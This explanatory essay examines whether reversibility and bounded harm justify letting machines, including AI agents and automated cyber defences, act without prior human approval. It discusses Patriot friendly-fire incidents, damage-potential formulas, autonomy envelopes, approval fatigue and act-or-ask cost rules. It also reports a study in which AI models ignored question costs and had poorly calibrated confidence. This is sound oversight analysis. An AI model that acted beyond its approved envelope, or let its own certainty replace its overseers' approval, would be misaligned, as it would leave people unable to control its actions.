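# Reversibility and Bounded Harm as Conditions for Accepting Fast Autonomous Action

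## What is the argument for letting machines act before a person can check?

Armed forces and the operators of large computer networks let some machines act without a person's prior approval. A common defence of this practice is that if people can undo a machine's mistake, and the harm cannot grow past a known limit, then waiting for permission may do more harm than the occasional error. An effect is *reversible* if the thing affected can return to its earlier function. Reversibility is a matter of degree, measured by the time and effort that recovery takes. Harm is *bounded* if it cannot exceed a limit known in advance, whatever the machine does wrong. People who make this argument usually add that a mistaken lethal attack meets neither condition, so a person should approve it beforehand.

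The first of two examples is a hypothetical mistake. Security software on an office network misidentifies an employee's large file transfer as data theft and disconnects her computer. She loses an afternoon, and a technician reads the log and reconnects the computer.

The second happened in 2003, during the invasion of Iraq. An American Patriot battery, which fires guided missiles at aircraft and incoming ballistic missiles, destroyed a US Navy F-18 and killed the pilot. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist, described the sequence in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Electromagnetic interference had put a false missile track on the radar. Commanders had kept the launchers on standby since Patriot shot down a British Tornado, so that someone would take a second look before firing. A battalion officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only that they prepare. But the batteries under the battalion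 were in automatic mode, in which that order caused the first available launcher to fire.

### Machine speed and the position of the person

*Machine speed* is a pace at which a machine acts, or has to act, before a person could review the action. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) gives the example of a power grid that may need to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds to stop failures from cascading, while regulatory procedures take minutes or longer. A person could not read and approve a request in the time available.

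Specialists describe a person's role by its position relative to a "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. CNAS's *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), a talk given to diplomats by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, set out the terms. A person *in the loop* approves each action beforehand. A person *on the loop* watches and can stop the machine, but it acts without waiting for approval. A person *out of the loop* cannot intervene in time. The terms apply to tasks more than to whole machines. For example, a self-driving car changes lanes on its own while a passenger picks the destination. An *approval gate*, a rule that a machine must get approval before certain kinds of action, puts a person in the loop for those actions only.

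At machine speed, a person on the loop tends to end up out of it, because a stop button only helps someone who has time to press it. In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that short decision windows and automation bias, people's readiness to trust a machine's output, turn supervision into rubber-stamping. A person in the loop can also fail to catch a machine's mistake. US Central Command found that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The aircraft's friend-or-foe transponder had failed, and the crew acted on the Patriot system's misidentification. So a machine acting alone should be compared with the check that a person could really have made, which is sometimes weak.

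In automated cyber defence, software monitors network traffic for intrusions and responds by isolating part of the network, blocking or rerouting traffic, or planting decoys. Most of this software follows rules that people wrote in advance; Yazdinejad and colleagues describe systems that choose freely among responses as largely conceptual or at an early stage. Volume, as well as speed, is a reason to automate. CNAS (2018) credited machines with letting the Pentagon's Defense Information Systems Agency process more than a billion defensive cyber operations. *Electronic warfare* is the military use of radio and other electromagnetic energy to jam, deceive, detect or protect equipment. An automated jammer might detect that an enemy radar has changed frequency and follow it without waiting for an operator.

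An autonomous weapon, as the US Defense Department's directive also defines it, is one that selects and engages targets without further human intervention once activated. A homing missile that an officer fires at a particular ship does not count. In a 2015 talk, CNAS counted at least 30 countries with limited autonomous weapons, which were supervised defences against rockets and missiles that arrive too fast and in too great a number for human operators to handle.

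*Lethal engagement* means using a weapon against a target in a way expected to kill, or likely to kill if the target is misidentified. The second half of the definition covers Patriot because a ballistic missile has nobody on board, but a misidentified aircraft does. It also covers cases where people survive by luck, as the crews did when Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15s in March 2026. New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) put the loss at nearly a quarter of a billion dollars, when accounts still differed on whether a Patriot or a fighter jet had fired.

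### The argument in four premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. In some tasks a person's prior approval would come too late, because the damage happens before anyone could review the machine's action.
2. Where approval would come too late, people may let a machine act without it, provided that the effects of its mistakes are reversible and the harm they do is bounded.
3. Cyber defence and electronic warfare meet both conditions.
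4. Lethal engagement meets neither.

The first three premises imply that machines may act without prior approval in cyber defence and electronic warfare when time is short. Premise 4 is meant to support the further conclusion that machines must not carry out lethal engagements without approval.

No single author appears to make the whole argument. Officials, lawyers, security agencies and campaigners each make part of it, often for reasons that have little to do with the other parts.

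Premise 1 has the widest backing. In 2016 Robert Work, then the Pentagon's second-ranking civilian, refused to delegate lethal authority to a machine. The Daily Herald's *The killer robot threat* reported that he allowed an exception for "things that go faster than human reaction time, like cyber or electronic warfare". His exception covers the same cases as the argument, but he justified it by speed and did not mention whether anyone could undo a mistake.

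Speed alone does not separate network defence from lethal fire, because missiles are also faster than human reactions. When Work discussed war at machine speed in a later interview, quoted in Hot Air's *Coming soon to a battlefield* (2019), he concluded that "you've got to delegate to machines". Even Hawley, a critic of Patriot's automatic mode, accepts that shooting down a ballistic missile is too complex and too quick for a person in the loop. The 2003 record shows the stakes on both sides. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counted eleven engagements by American Patriot units, of which nine hit ballistic missiles and two hit friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Synthesized Command & Control*, argue more generally that by the time an AI asks its overseer to approve a specific strike, it is already too late. Premise 1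 alone would therefore justify automatic lethal fire as readily as automatic network defence, so the argument needs the two conditions in Premise 2 to distinguish them.

Premise 1 does not hold for everything in cyber defence either. The law professor Peter Margulies (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold*, contrasts two attacks on an imaginary country. In an all-out assault on its power grid, waiting even minutes could leave the country helpless. But if officials discover malicious emails addressed to power plant staff, they have time to sweep the network and warn people. Much of the evidence for haste falls between these two cases. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*, cites an industry tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack using it.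 That average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. This is a good reason to stop taking weeks over a repair, but a weaker reason to drop human review altogether, since a reviewer can do a fair amount in several hours.

Premise 2 comes mostly from security practitioners. It rests on the idea that people should consider how much damage a failing autonomous system could do before a person can correct it, which the analyst Paul Scharre calls *damage potential*. The Australian Signals Directorate's joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), applies a similar idea to AI agents, which are AI models that use tools to carry out tasks. In passages quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, the guidance calls for human approval "where the cost of error is high", as with system resets or the deletion of critical records, and puts "resilience, reversibility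 and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. This implies that agents may take some other actions without approval, but it doesn't give them general permission to do so.

Yazdinejad and colleagues propose a design for the bounding half of Premise 2. Operators would write an "autonomy envelope" for each defensive system, listing the actions it may take and the equipment it must never alter by itself, and setting a time limit and a safe state to fall back to. The system would also have to restrict itself and call a person when its confidence drops below a threshold, or when the estimated risk or the effect on outsiders rises above one. An enforced list and a timer still apply when the software's assessment of the situation is completely wrong. A confidence threshold is a weaker bound because it depends on the software's own estimate, which may itself be wrong, so it does not cap harm "whatever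 the machine does wrong".

Support for Premise 3 is weaker than its popularity suggests. Margulies writes that moving from physical to cyber operations "mutes, but does not eliminate" the worry about machines attacking the wrong people. He reasons that cyber operations do not target persons directly, but that does not make them reversible or bounded. He also gives reasons to doubt that their harm is bounded. An attack on a hospital's systems can injure patients, and a response aimed at one country can affect a third whose companies rent servers in the targeted country. On reversibility, an article excerpted by OODA Loop contrasts a bullet with an operation that encrypts an enemy's data and decrypts it after a deal. That effect is reversible because the attacker designed it to be and kept the key, so the example does not show that cyber effects in general are reversible. Electronic warfare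 is included in the argument largely because of a remark by Work, which was about speed rather than reversibility or bounded harm.

The Cipher Brief's contributor comes closest to making the whole argument. The piece argues that waiting for human review can mean losing in cyber conflict, where failure means "a compromised network rather than a destroyed building", while in physical attack "the stakes are final". It calls for rules that separate reversible from irreversible actions and contained from uncontained effects, but proposes none, and holds that the evidence needed to trust most of these systems does not yet exist. On lethal systems, it warns against rushing and leaves the question open. Arguments about cyber operations and lethal weapons are rarely brought together, and the reason may be partly institutional. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Cyber Operations*, a 2017 paper from UNIDIR,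 the UN's disarmament research institute, observed that international talks on autonomous weapons concentrate on conventional ones, so the diplomats debating lethal weapons have mostly not discussed cyber operations.

### Enough, or required?

Under Premise 2, reversibility and bounded harm are together *sufficient* to permit delegation where time is short. The ban on automatic lethal engagement needs a *necessary* condition, one without which delegation is forbidden, and this does not follow from Premise 2. A passport is enough to prove someone's age, but a person without one may still have a driving licence. Similarly, lethal engagement could fail both conditions and still be justified by some other consideration, such as the number of people a missile would kill if nobody fired in time.

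To get the ban, a defender has to add something like this:

5. People may let a machine act without prior approval *only if* the effects of its mistakes are reversible and the harm they do is bounded.

Someone can accept Premise 2 and reject Premise 5 without contradiction. Governments that run supervised missile defences seem to do roughly that, since their systems can fire before anyone approves the shot. Governments can be wrong, so their practice does not refute Premise 5 as a moral claim, but it does mean the claim needs its own argument. Campaigners against autonomous weapons do not usually supply that argument. The UN Secretary-General, quoted in Washington Examiner's *Should a robot decide who dies on the battlefield?*, says that "some decisions must remain forever human", above all the taking of a life. This objection is about who decides. It would apply even if the machine never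 made a mistake, so it does not depend on reversibility or bounded harm.

Premise 2 combines reversibility with bounded harm, and reversibility alone looks too weak. Suppose the software from the opening example disconnects a hospital's network instead of one desk. Technicians can restore every machine by evening, but that doesn't help a patient who needed one at noon. The effect on the network is reversible, while the harm to people who depended on it in the meantime has no limit. Bounded harm alone does better if the limit is low. A filter that can destroy at most one junk email a day, with no copy kept, acts irreversibly, yet hardly anyone would want to approve each deletion by hand. A high limit is worth little, however. Even a missile battery's damage is bounded, in a sense, by the missiles it has loaded. Premise 4 is therefore strictly true only if "bounded" means bounded at a level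 that people could accept beforehand.

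## What do "reversible" and "bounded" mean?

A mistaken disconnection in an office is easy to tell apart from a mistaken missile launch. Most cases under Premise 2 fall between the two, and whether fast autonomous action is acceptable in those cases depends on exactly what "reversible" and "bounded" mean.

The definition of reversibility as a return to earlier function comes from a US military rule on non-lethal weapons, such as rubber bullets and devices for stopping vehicles. The Department of Defense's *Non-Lethal Weapons (NLW) Human Effects Characterization* (2012), or Instruction 3200.19, calls this earlier function the target's "pre-engagement functionality". Recovery is measured by time and effort, but there is no cut-off, such as a number of hours, at which an effect stops being reversible. Officials want non-lethal weapons to have "relatively reversible effects" and accept that some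 uses will kill or maim.

For people, the Department of Defense uses a different measure, the "risk of significant injury". This is the chance that a weapon directly causes death, permanent injury, or any injury that needs more than basic first aid. A bruise that a soldier can treat alone or with a comrade's help does not count. A significant injury can still be reversible, because an injury that needs resuscitation or surgery counts even if the patient recovers completely.

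The US Joint Chiefs of Staff draw a related distinction in their manual on cyberspace operations, *JP 3-12* (2018). *Degrading* a target cuts its capacity by a stated percentage. *Disrupting* it denies its use completely but temporarily, normally with a planned start and stop. *Destroying* it denies its use completely and irreparably. But the Joint Chiefs add that destruction is "scoped according to the span of a conflict", because people can rebuild many targets with enough time and resources. Hillebrand and Ault (2023) reproduce this wording from the 2022 edition in *Strategic Cyberspace Operations Primer*.

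"Irreparably" therefore means something like "not before the war is over". If engineers need three months to rebuild a data centre, its loss is destruction in a six-week war but arguably disruption in a three-year one, and nobody knows at the start how long the war will last. The civilians who depend on the data centre also have needs that continue after the war. A planned stop time is part of what the attacker intends, so it is a poor guide to what happens when software hits the wrong network, which is the case Premise 2 addresses.

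### State, function and compensation

Suppose the security software wrongly wipes an accountant's laptop. A technician could load last night's backup, which would return the laptop to an earlier *state*, without today's work. The technician could instead give her a new laptop with the same programs, which would restore the *function* but not the old laptop. Her employer could also pay her overtime to redo the lost work, which would *compensate* her but restore neither the state nor the function.

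The Department of Defense defines reversibility by function, which is sensible, since hardly anyone cares whether each file sits in the same place on the disk. But whether an effect counts as reversible then depends on what counts as the target, which in the same glossary can be a piece of equipment, a force or a capability. If a missile destroys a radar and the owner installs a spare, the air-defence capability is restored even though the original radar is not. By the same reasoning, an army that replaces its dead has returned a "force" to its earlier functionality. The separate measure for injuries avoids that absurd result by looking at the people hit. A similar problem arises with computer networks, where an operator can truthfully report that a network is running normally again even though one of its customers has lost everything.

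Compensation also varies in how close it comes to restoration. In *Loss and Damage from Climate Change*, edited by Mechler and Bouwer, Serdeczny applies the political philosopher Robert Goodin's distinction between compensation that gives people the means to pursue the same ends as before and compensation that leaves them equally well off overall but pursuing different ends. Goodin thinks the first kind is morally better, because the second forces people to change their goals, as if everything they cared about were "one undifferentiated mass". The accountant's overtime pay lets her finish the same accounts. A historian who loses the only recordings of people now dead can at best use a payment to start a different project.

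Compensation affects whether people should tolerate a mistake, but it should not count as reversal. If it did, every harm that can be compensated would be reversible, including a death for which a government pays the family.

### The sense in which nothing can be undone

Someone might object that no effect is really reversible. Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that every loss is irreversible in a trivial sense, because time runs in one direction. A man who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working has lost those working hours for good, and the employee whose computer the software disconnected will not get her afternoon back either. On this reading, Premise 2 would permit no action.

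Sunstein keeps two more useful senses of "irreversible". In the first, a loss is irreversible because it closes off a choice that people may want later, when they know more. He applies this sense mainly to climate change. In the second, a loss is irreversible because the thing lost, such as an extinct species, is different in kind from anything that could replace it. He repeats the distinction in *Irreversibility* (2010), where he notes that the concept also matters in medicine and public health.

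Both senses apply to machines' mistakes. Software that deletes the only copy of a security log prevents an investigation that someone might want to open next month. A death fits the other sense, because it is a loss of a distinctive kind. The employee's lost afternoon fits neither sense, since a later deadline or extra pay more or less makes up for it. Some losses are harder to classify. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, also calls a loss irreparable if people can do something about it but not enough, and he allows that outsiders may never know whether it was enough.

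"Reversible" has several technical meanings. Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, separates thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of irreversibility, and considers whether each is purely descriptive or partly evaluative. In thermodynamics, complete reversibility is an idealisation that no real process achieves. A doctor who calls nerve damage irreversible means that no available treatment will restore the function. An investor who calls a factory an irreversible investment means that selling it would not recover the money spent on it.

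Calling a change reversible or irreversible can involve a value judgment that is easy to overlook. In *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024) reviewed 91 scientific articles that relied on these concepts and found that about three-quarters did not define them. They also observe that calling a change irreversible can amount to deciding that reversing it would cost too much. An engineer who labels an action reversible may likewise be deciding, without saying so, that somebody else can afford to undo it.

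Buhr and colleagues quote two definitions of irreversibility from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. In its fifth assessment, the panel called a change irreversible if natural recovery would take substantially longer than the change itself had taken. By that test, almost anything a machine does at machine speed is irreversible. If software disconnects a computer in a millisecond and a technician needs ten minutes to reconnect it, recovery takes 600,000 times as long as the change. In its sixth assessment, the panel instead compared recovery time with "the time scale of interest", which works much better for machines' mistakes. That time scale might be a working day for an office worker, but it is a few minutes for a patient whose ventilator depends on the network.

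### By whom, at whose cost and how soon

Whether an effect is reversible depends on whose time scale is used and who is able to reverse it. Criminals who encrypt a company's files and demand a ransom can decrypt them, but the company can't. Hillebrand and Ault write that even after payment, the criminals only "purportedly" provide a way to recover the files. If a military operation encrypts an enemy's data until the two sides reach a deal, the enemy is just as dependent on the attacker's goodwill.

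Mistakes by defensive software are usually easier to reverse, because the operator has the means and a motive to correct them on its own network. But if the software blocks traffic from an outside company, that company cannot lift the block and may not know whom to call.

Costs can fall on outsiders too. The operator pays the technician who removes the block, but the outside company loses a day's orders. Recovery also depends on resources. A bank with good backups and a night shift might recover within an hour from a deletion that would put a small shop out of business. One mistake can also make the next one irreversible. If software deletes the backups on Monday, a deletion on Tuesday that could have been undone becomes permanent.

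In Premise 2, a mistake's effect is reversible if someone who is available, and willing to put in the money and effort required, can restore the affected thing to its earlier function before the interruption itself causes serious harm. The last condition accounts for cases like that of the hospital patient who needed the network at noon.

### Errors that nobody notices

Somebody has to know about a mistake before they can reverse it. An employee whose computer goes offline will complain within minutes, but one whose pension record the software has altered may not find out for years. Suppose the company keeps backups for 30 days and someone discovers the altered record on day 45. The alteration was reversible for a month and then became much harder to reverse, even though nobody changed the record again. So people have to notice a mistake, find its cause and start the repair while it can still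 be undone.

Attackers exploit this delay. According to *JP 3-12*, when an attacker manipulates information to cause physical damage, the network "may appear to operate normally" until later effects reveal what happened. A software error can go unnoticed in the same way, even though no one meant to hide it.

People can also notice that something is wrong well before they know what to reverse. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, recounts the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Within 13 seconds, several automatic safety systems had activated and the operators had reacted. But the operators needed eight minutes to discover that a valve in the emergency cooling system was closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that a pressure valve was stuck open. A repair tag hid one indicator light, the other had failed, and the control room had some 2,000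 alarms. In the meantime, the operators took some steps that turned out to be wrong.

One way around the problem is to make an effect end by default. If a block on a computer expires after an hour unless a person renews it, a mistaken block ends even if nobody notices the mistake. The drawback is that a real intruder also regains access if nobody renews the block. Expiry also helps only with effects that must be sustained, such as a block, and can't restore a deleted file.

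### Damage potential

A system's *damage potential*, the harm it could do before anyone corrects it, depends partly on what Scharre calls *inherent hazard*, meaning how bad the consequences can be if the system does its task wrongly in a given place. A self-driving car is less hazardous on a closed track than on a crowded street. It also depends on how fast the system acts and how long a person takes to correct it. Scharre puts this in words, but a simple formula captures the main idea:

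damage potential = harm per action × actions per second × seconds until correction

The last term covers the whole delay, including the time to notice the failure, understand it and stop the machine.

Suppose security software starts to isolate healthy computers at a rate of 50 a second, and an analyst needs 240 seconds to stop it. By then 12,000 computers are offline. An analyst who is twice as fast still loses 6,000, and one who somehow manages it in 30 seconds loses 1,500. Now suppose that a separate program counts the isolations and blocks any further ones after 200. The software reaches that limit in four seconds, probably before the analyst has looked up. The result is 200 computers whether the analyst takes 240 seconds or has gone home for the night. With a limit of this kind, the formula becomes:

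damage potential = harm per action × the smaller of (actions per second × seconds until correction) and the limit

Without the limit, the figure of 12,000 is only an estimate based on a guess about how quickly a person will react. If the analyst is away for three hours, the same calculation gives 540,000, which for most organisations means every computer they own. A low damage potential therefore counts as bounded harm only if something other than the analyst's speed caps the damage and the failing software cannot change that cap.

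A limit also makes mistakes easier to reverse. If a technician needs ten minutes to check and reconnect each computer, a team of 20 needs 100 hours to restore 12,000 computers and 100 minutes to restore 200. An action that is easy to undo once may be very hard to undo thousands of times because staff time is limited. The two conditions are therefore less separate than Premise 2 makes them look.

The example simplifies by treating every isolation as equally harmful. Isolating 200 reception computers would do far less harm than isolating 200 computers that include an intensive care unit's monitors or the server that handles everyone's passwords. The counter limits the number of actions, so it limits total harm only if someone has also limited how much harm a single action can do.

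### Different kinds of limit

Operators can restrict an autonomous system in several ways, and most of these have a counterpart among the features of weapons that Scharre discusses.

| Limit on | Example for the isolation software | Counterpart in a weapon | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each action | One command disconnects one computer | Size of the warhead | The software repeats the command |
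| Each period | Ten computers a minute | Speed of firing | It disconnects 14,400 in a day if nobody notices |
| Area | One building's network | Geographic reach | It disconnects everything in the building |
| Permissions | It may disconnect desktops but never servers | Types of target | It disconnects every desktop |
| Total | 200 computers, then it stops | Amount of ammunition carried | It picks the worst 200 to disconnect |

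A limit per period slows the harm, but a person still has to notice and intervene. At ten computers a minute, the analyst who takes 240 seconds loses only 40, fewer than under the total limit, but the count keeps rising until someone notices. A "total" limit that resets every midnight has the same weakness, because it is really a limit per day.

Area limits suit physical weapons better than networks. Scharre compares two weapons that home in on radar signals. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a known or likely radar that its operator has chosen. The Harpy, a drone that crashes into its target, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. Each can hit at most one wrong target, but Scharre assigns the Harpy the greater damage potential because it has more time and space to find one. The extra time and space make a mistake more likely without raising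 the number of wrong targets the Harpy can hit. But a wider search area can also make the worst case worse, because it may contain something the operator would never have fired towards.

Physical distance gives little protection on a network. Hillebrand and Ault warn that the effects of cyber operations can cross borders, and that unforeseen links make knock-on effects hard to predict. Software confined to one building may still cause harm elsewhere if it takes down a local server that a clinic in another country relies on.

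Permissions mainly limit the harm each action can cause, so they work best alongside a limit on the total. If the software can never touch servers or medical equipment and must stop after 200 desktops, its operator can describe the worst case in advance and decide whether it is acceptable, as Premise 2 requires.

A total limit also creates a weakness, because an attacker who learns of it could provoke 200 false alarms and then break in while the software waits for a person. A higher limit makes this attack harder but allows the software to make larger mistakes.

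### Copies that fail together

Organisations usually run more than one copy of a program. Suppose a company installs the isolation software in 60 offices and limits each copy to 200 computers, which keeps the worst case in each office modest. If one bad update makes every copy fail on the same morning, the company still loses 60 × 200 = 12,000 computers, as many as it would have lost with a single copy, no limit and a slow analyst.

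Scharre therefore argues that militaries must consider the aggregate damage potential of all the systems of one type operating at once. People tend to make different mistakes, so thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same one simultaneously, but identical machines share the same flaws and can all fail together. On their first deployment to the Pacific, eight F-22 fighter jets suffered a total computer failure when they crossed the international date line, a problem that testing had not revealed.

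An average can hide this problem. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance per year of failing and isolating its full 200 computers. Whether or not the failures are linked, the company would lose an average of 60 × 1% × 200 = 120 computers a year. The chance that all 60 copies fail in the same year is effectively zero if the failures are independent (0.01 multiplied by itself 60 times), but 1% if they all come from one shared flaw. A manager who looked only at the average could not tell a company that loses a few hundred computers in a bad year from one that occasionally loses 12,000 in a morning.

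To bound the harm, the company has to set its limit for all the copies together. It could have them draw on one shared allowance of 200 isolations. But every copy must then be able to reach the shared counter, and an attack on the network may cut that connection just when the software is busiest. A copy that loses contact must either stop, which leaves its office undefended, or continue without a limit. The company could instead divide the allowance in advance and give each office three isolations. That needs no communication, but three may be too few to stop a real intruder.

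## Why would these conditions justify acting without asking?

Stopping to ask takes time for both the machine and the person who answers, but a machine that acts without asking will sometimes make mistakes. Reversibility and bounded harm make those mistakes less serious. If they are minor enough, the time saved by not asking outweighs the harm they do.

### A rule for acting or asking

Suppose that asking first costs *d* on average, through delay. If the machine acts at once, it makes a mistake with probability *p*. A share *q* of its mistakes are irreversible, and each of those causes a permanent loss *L*. People can undo the rest, at a repair cost of *c* each. On average, acting at once then costs:

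cost of acting = p × [q × L + (1 − q) × c]

The machine should act without asking if this comes to less than *d*.

Suppose security software can isolate computers, and *d* is £200, *p* is 1%, *c* is £500 and *L* is £2 million, perhaps because a computer holds the only copy of a valuable archive. If every mistake is reversible (*q* = 0), acting costs 1% × £500 = £5 on average, which is less than *d*, so the software should act. If 2% of mistakes are irreversible, acting costs 1% × (£40,000 + £490), or about £405, which is more than *d*, so it should ask. The answer changes when *q* is just under 1%, or about one irreversible mistake in every 10,000 actions.

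Reversibility lowers *q*, while a bound on harm caps *L* and *c*. The software needs both, because even if only 0.1% of mistakes are irreversible, acting costs about £25 when *L* is £2 million but about £2,005 when *L* is £200 million. Nobody can calculate this cost without knowing how large *L* could be.

The conditions also make the choice between acting and asking depend less on *p*. When every mistake is reversible and costs £500 to repair, acting is better than asking at any error rate below 40%. If 2% of mistakes are irreversible, acting is better only when the error rate is below about 0.5%. After six trials without a mistake, a tester could be 95% confident that the error rate is below 40%, but would need about 600 to be equally confident that it is below 0.5%. In both cases the trials have to resemble real use. This is probably the best argument for the two conditions, because operators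 often have to decide what a machine may do before they have much experience of its mistakes.

Ghanem (2026) writes in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that reversibility "converts an error into a cost". He calls it the most important of five criteria for deciding how far to automate a security action. The other four are the severity of a mistake, the time available for review, the existence of an independent check, and an adversary's ability to influence the machine. The rule above doesn't support ranking reversibility first in general, because a large enough *L* can outweigh a very small *q*.

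### What a reviewer adds

The rule assumes that the reviewer always catches the machine's mistakes. If the reviewer catches only a share *r* of them, asking is worthwhile only when *r* × the cost of acting is greater than *d*. In the example with 2% irreversible mistakes, a reviewer who catches 80% of mistakes saves £324 on average, which justifies the £200 delay, but one who catches 40% saves only £162.

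Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, apply a similar rule to a robot that has just failed at a task and can either act on its own diagnosis or ask a person what went wrong. The right repair counts as a loss of 1 unit, a wrong repair adds 10 (for doing it, undoing it and starting over), and a question adds 3. The person gives the right answer 80% of the time, an unhelpful one 15% of the time and a wrong one 5% of the time. A robot whose diagnosis is right 40% of the time has an expected loss of 7.0 from acting and 5.4 from asking, so it should ask. At 80% accuracy, the expected loss is 3.0 from acting and 4.8 from asking, so it should act. Acting becomes the better choice above about 59% accuracy. That threshold rises to 82% if a question adds only 1 unit, and if a question adds 10, the robot should never ask.

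In simulated tests with a scripted answerer, AI models did not follow this rule. They did not change how often they asked when the cost of a question changed fourfold, and their stated confidence barely predicted whether they were right. Pathak and Krishna conclude that designers should base the decision to ask on measured accuracy and stated costs. By the same reasoning, the people who deploy a machine should decide when it must ask, rather than leave that to the machine's own sense of certainty.

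They should also measure how many of this machine's own mistakes the reviewer catches. Ghanem warns that a checker can miss the same errors as whatever it checks, and that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view loses some independence from it. Suppose a reviewer misses 20% of the errors planted by a tester, but 50% of the machine's own errors because its explanations are persuasive. Asking her now saves £202 on average, but the delay costs £200, so it is barely worthwhile.

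The burden of asking also varies. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) count the interruption and the time spent answering as well as the delay. One person may oversee several AI agents, so a question from one can hold up the others. Wang, Liu and Wang prove that no ranking of questions is optimal if it treats each agent separately. In 864 simulated cases, a method that estimated how pairs of tasks delay each other reduced the total burden by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules. They also find that asking early may be better when an agent has other work to do while it waits.

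People can give worse answers when an agent asks them too many questions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" by reflex. An unnecessary question therefore wastes £200 and makes the reviewer less likely to catch the next serious mistake.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Asking and waiting are both ways to get more information before acting. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a separate paper the same year, developed the idea that waiting before an irreversible decision can have a value of its own. If useful information will arrive later, keeping a choice open is worth something beyond the expected gain from the best choice available now. Economists call this extra value *quasi-option value*.

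Suppose a landowner can clear a forest for farming. The farm would earn £100,000 in total, including £10,000 in the first year. Botanists need a year to survey the forest for a valuable plant, and there is a 40% chance they will find one. From the second year, the forest would be worth £200,000 if they do and £10,000 if they don't.

| Choice | Plant found (40%) | No plant (60%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
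| Clear the forest now | £100,000 | £100,000 | £100,000 |
| Keep the forest for good | £200,000 | £10,000 | £86,000 |
| Wait for the survey, then choose | £200,000 | £90,000 | £134,000 |

An owner who had to commit today would clear the forest, but waiting is worth £34,000 more because the owner can keep the forest if it proves valuable and farm the land if it does not. That £34,000 is the quasi-option value, as defined in the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a handbook on cost-benefit analysis.

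Now suppose, unrealistically, that the owner could restore the forest after a year for £10,000. Clearing at once would bring in £10,000 in the first year, which would pay for the restoration if the botanists found the plant. The owner would end up with £200,000 in that case and £100,000 otherwise, an average of £140,000, so clearing now would be better than waiting. More generally, when an action is easy to undo, people can take it before finding out whether it was a mistake.

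Taking a reversible step first can also avoid some of the hard choices between acting and asking. Software that finds a suspicious file can move it somewhere it cannot run, then ask a person whether to delete it. The move deals with the urgent danger, and the file is still there if the suspicion was wrong.

Waiting has quasi-option value only if it can reduce the uncertainty, as the OECD chapter notes. A reviewer who sees only the summary that the software saw may have little to add, whereas one who can telephone the file's owner may settle the matter. Adding a separate bonus for quasi-option value to the rule above would count this benefit twice, because the reviewer's catch rate already reflects what she can find out.

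The effect may also be modest in practice. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests, which found that uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that irreversibility favours caution more widely than economists had recognised, though not always when people care strongly about keeping their consumption even over time. This exception probably matters little for most of the actions at issue here, because the original result covers all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to delete a file.

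### When waiting does lasting damage

People can also lose something for good by waiting. The OECD chapter points out that money spent on cutting emissions may be unrecoverable, but the warming that happens while governments wait for better science may also be irreversible. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) includes a penalty for lasting damage in a simple model of this choice. When the penalty is large enough, acting now is better than waiting. Waiting can still be best if scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly.

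Asking can also cost more than acting when an intruder works faster than a reviewer. Suppose that in one alert out of 100, an intruder destroys the £2 million archive while the reviewer is still reading. This adds £20,000 to the average cost of asking. Acting at once costs about £405, even if 2% of mistakes are irreversible, so the software should act. On cost alone, Premise 5 is too strict because it would forbid this. It allows a machine to act without approval *only if* its mistakes are reversible and bounded.

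Ghanem proposes an envelope of permitted actions much like that of Yazdinejad and colleagues. If an action falls outside it and cannot wait for approval, the machine is not allowed to take it. This rule guards against the temptation, which the example creates, to justify letting a machine act by imagining a disaster that it would prevent. However, some real disasters will happen because nobody authorised the machine to stop them.

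Judges face the same problem when someone asks for a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies until a trial can settle the dispute. The American judge Richard Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, wrote that a judge in this position should minimise the costs of being mistaken. His formula is to grant the injunction if:

P × harm to the plaintiff from refusing > (1 − P) × harm to the defendant from granting

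*P* is the chance that the plaintiff will win at trial, and each harm includes only what a later judgment could not repair. Suppose the plaintiff has a 40% chance of winning and would irreparably lose $10 million without an injunction, while the defendant would irreparably lose $5 million with one. The judge compares $4 million (40% of $10 million) with $3 million (60% of $5 million). She should grant the injunction, although the plaintiff will probably lose the trial.

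A law review article, *Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure*, calls this kind of quantification "an abomination in theory and practice". Posner accepted that judges usually cannot put numbers on the factors, and offered the formula only as an aid to analysis.

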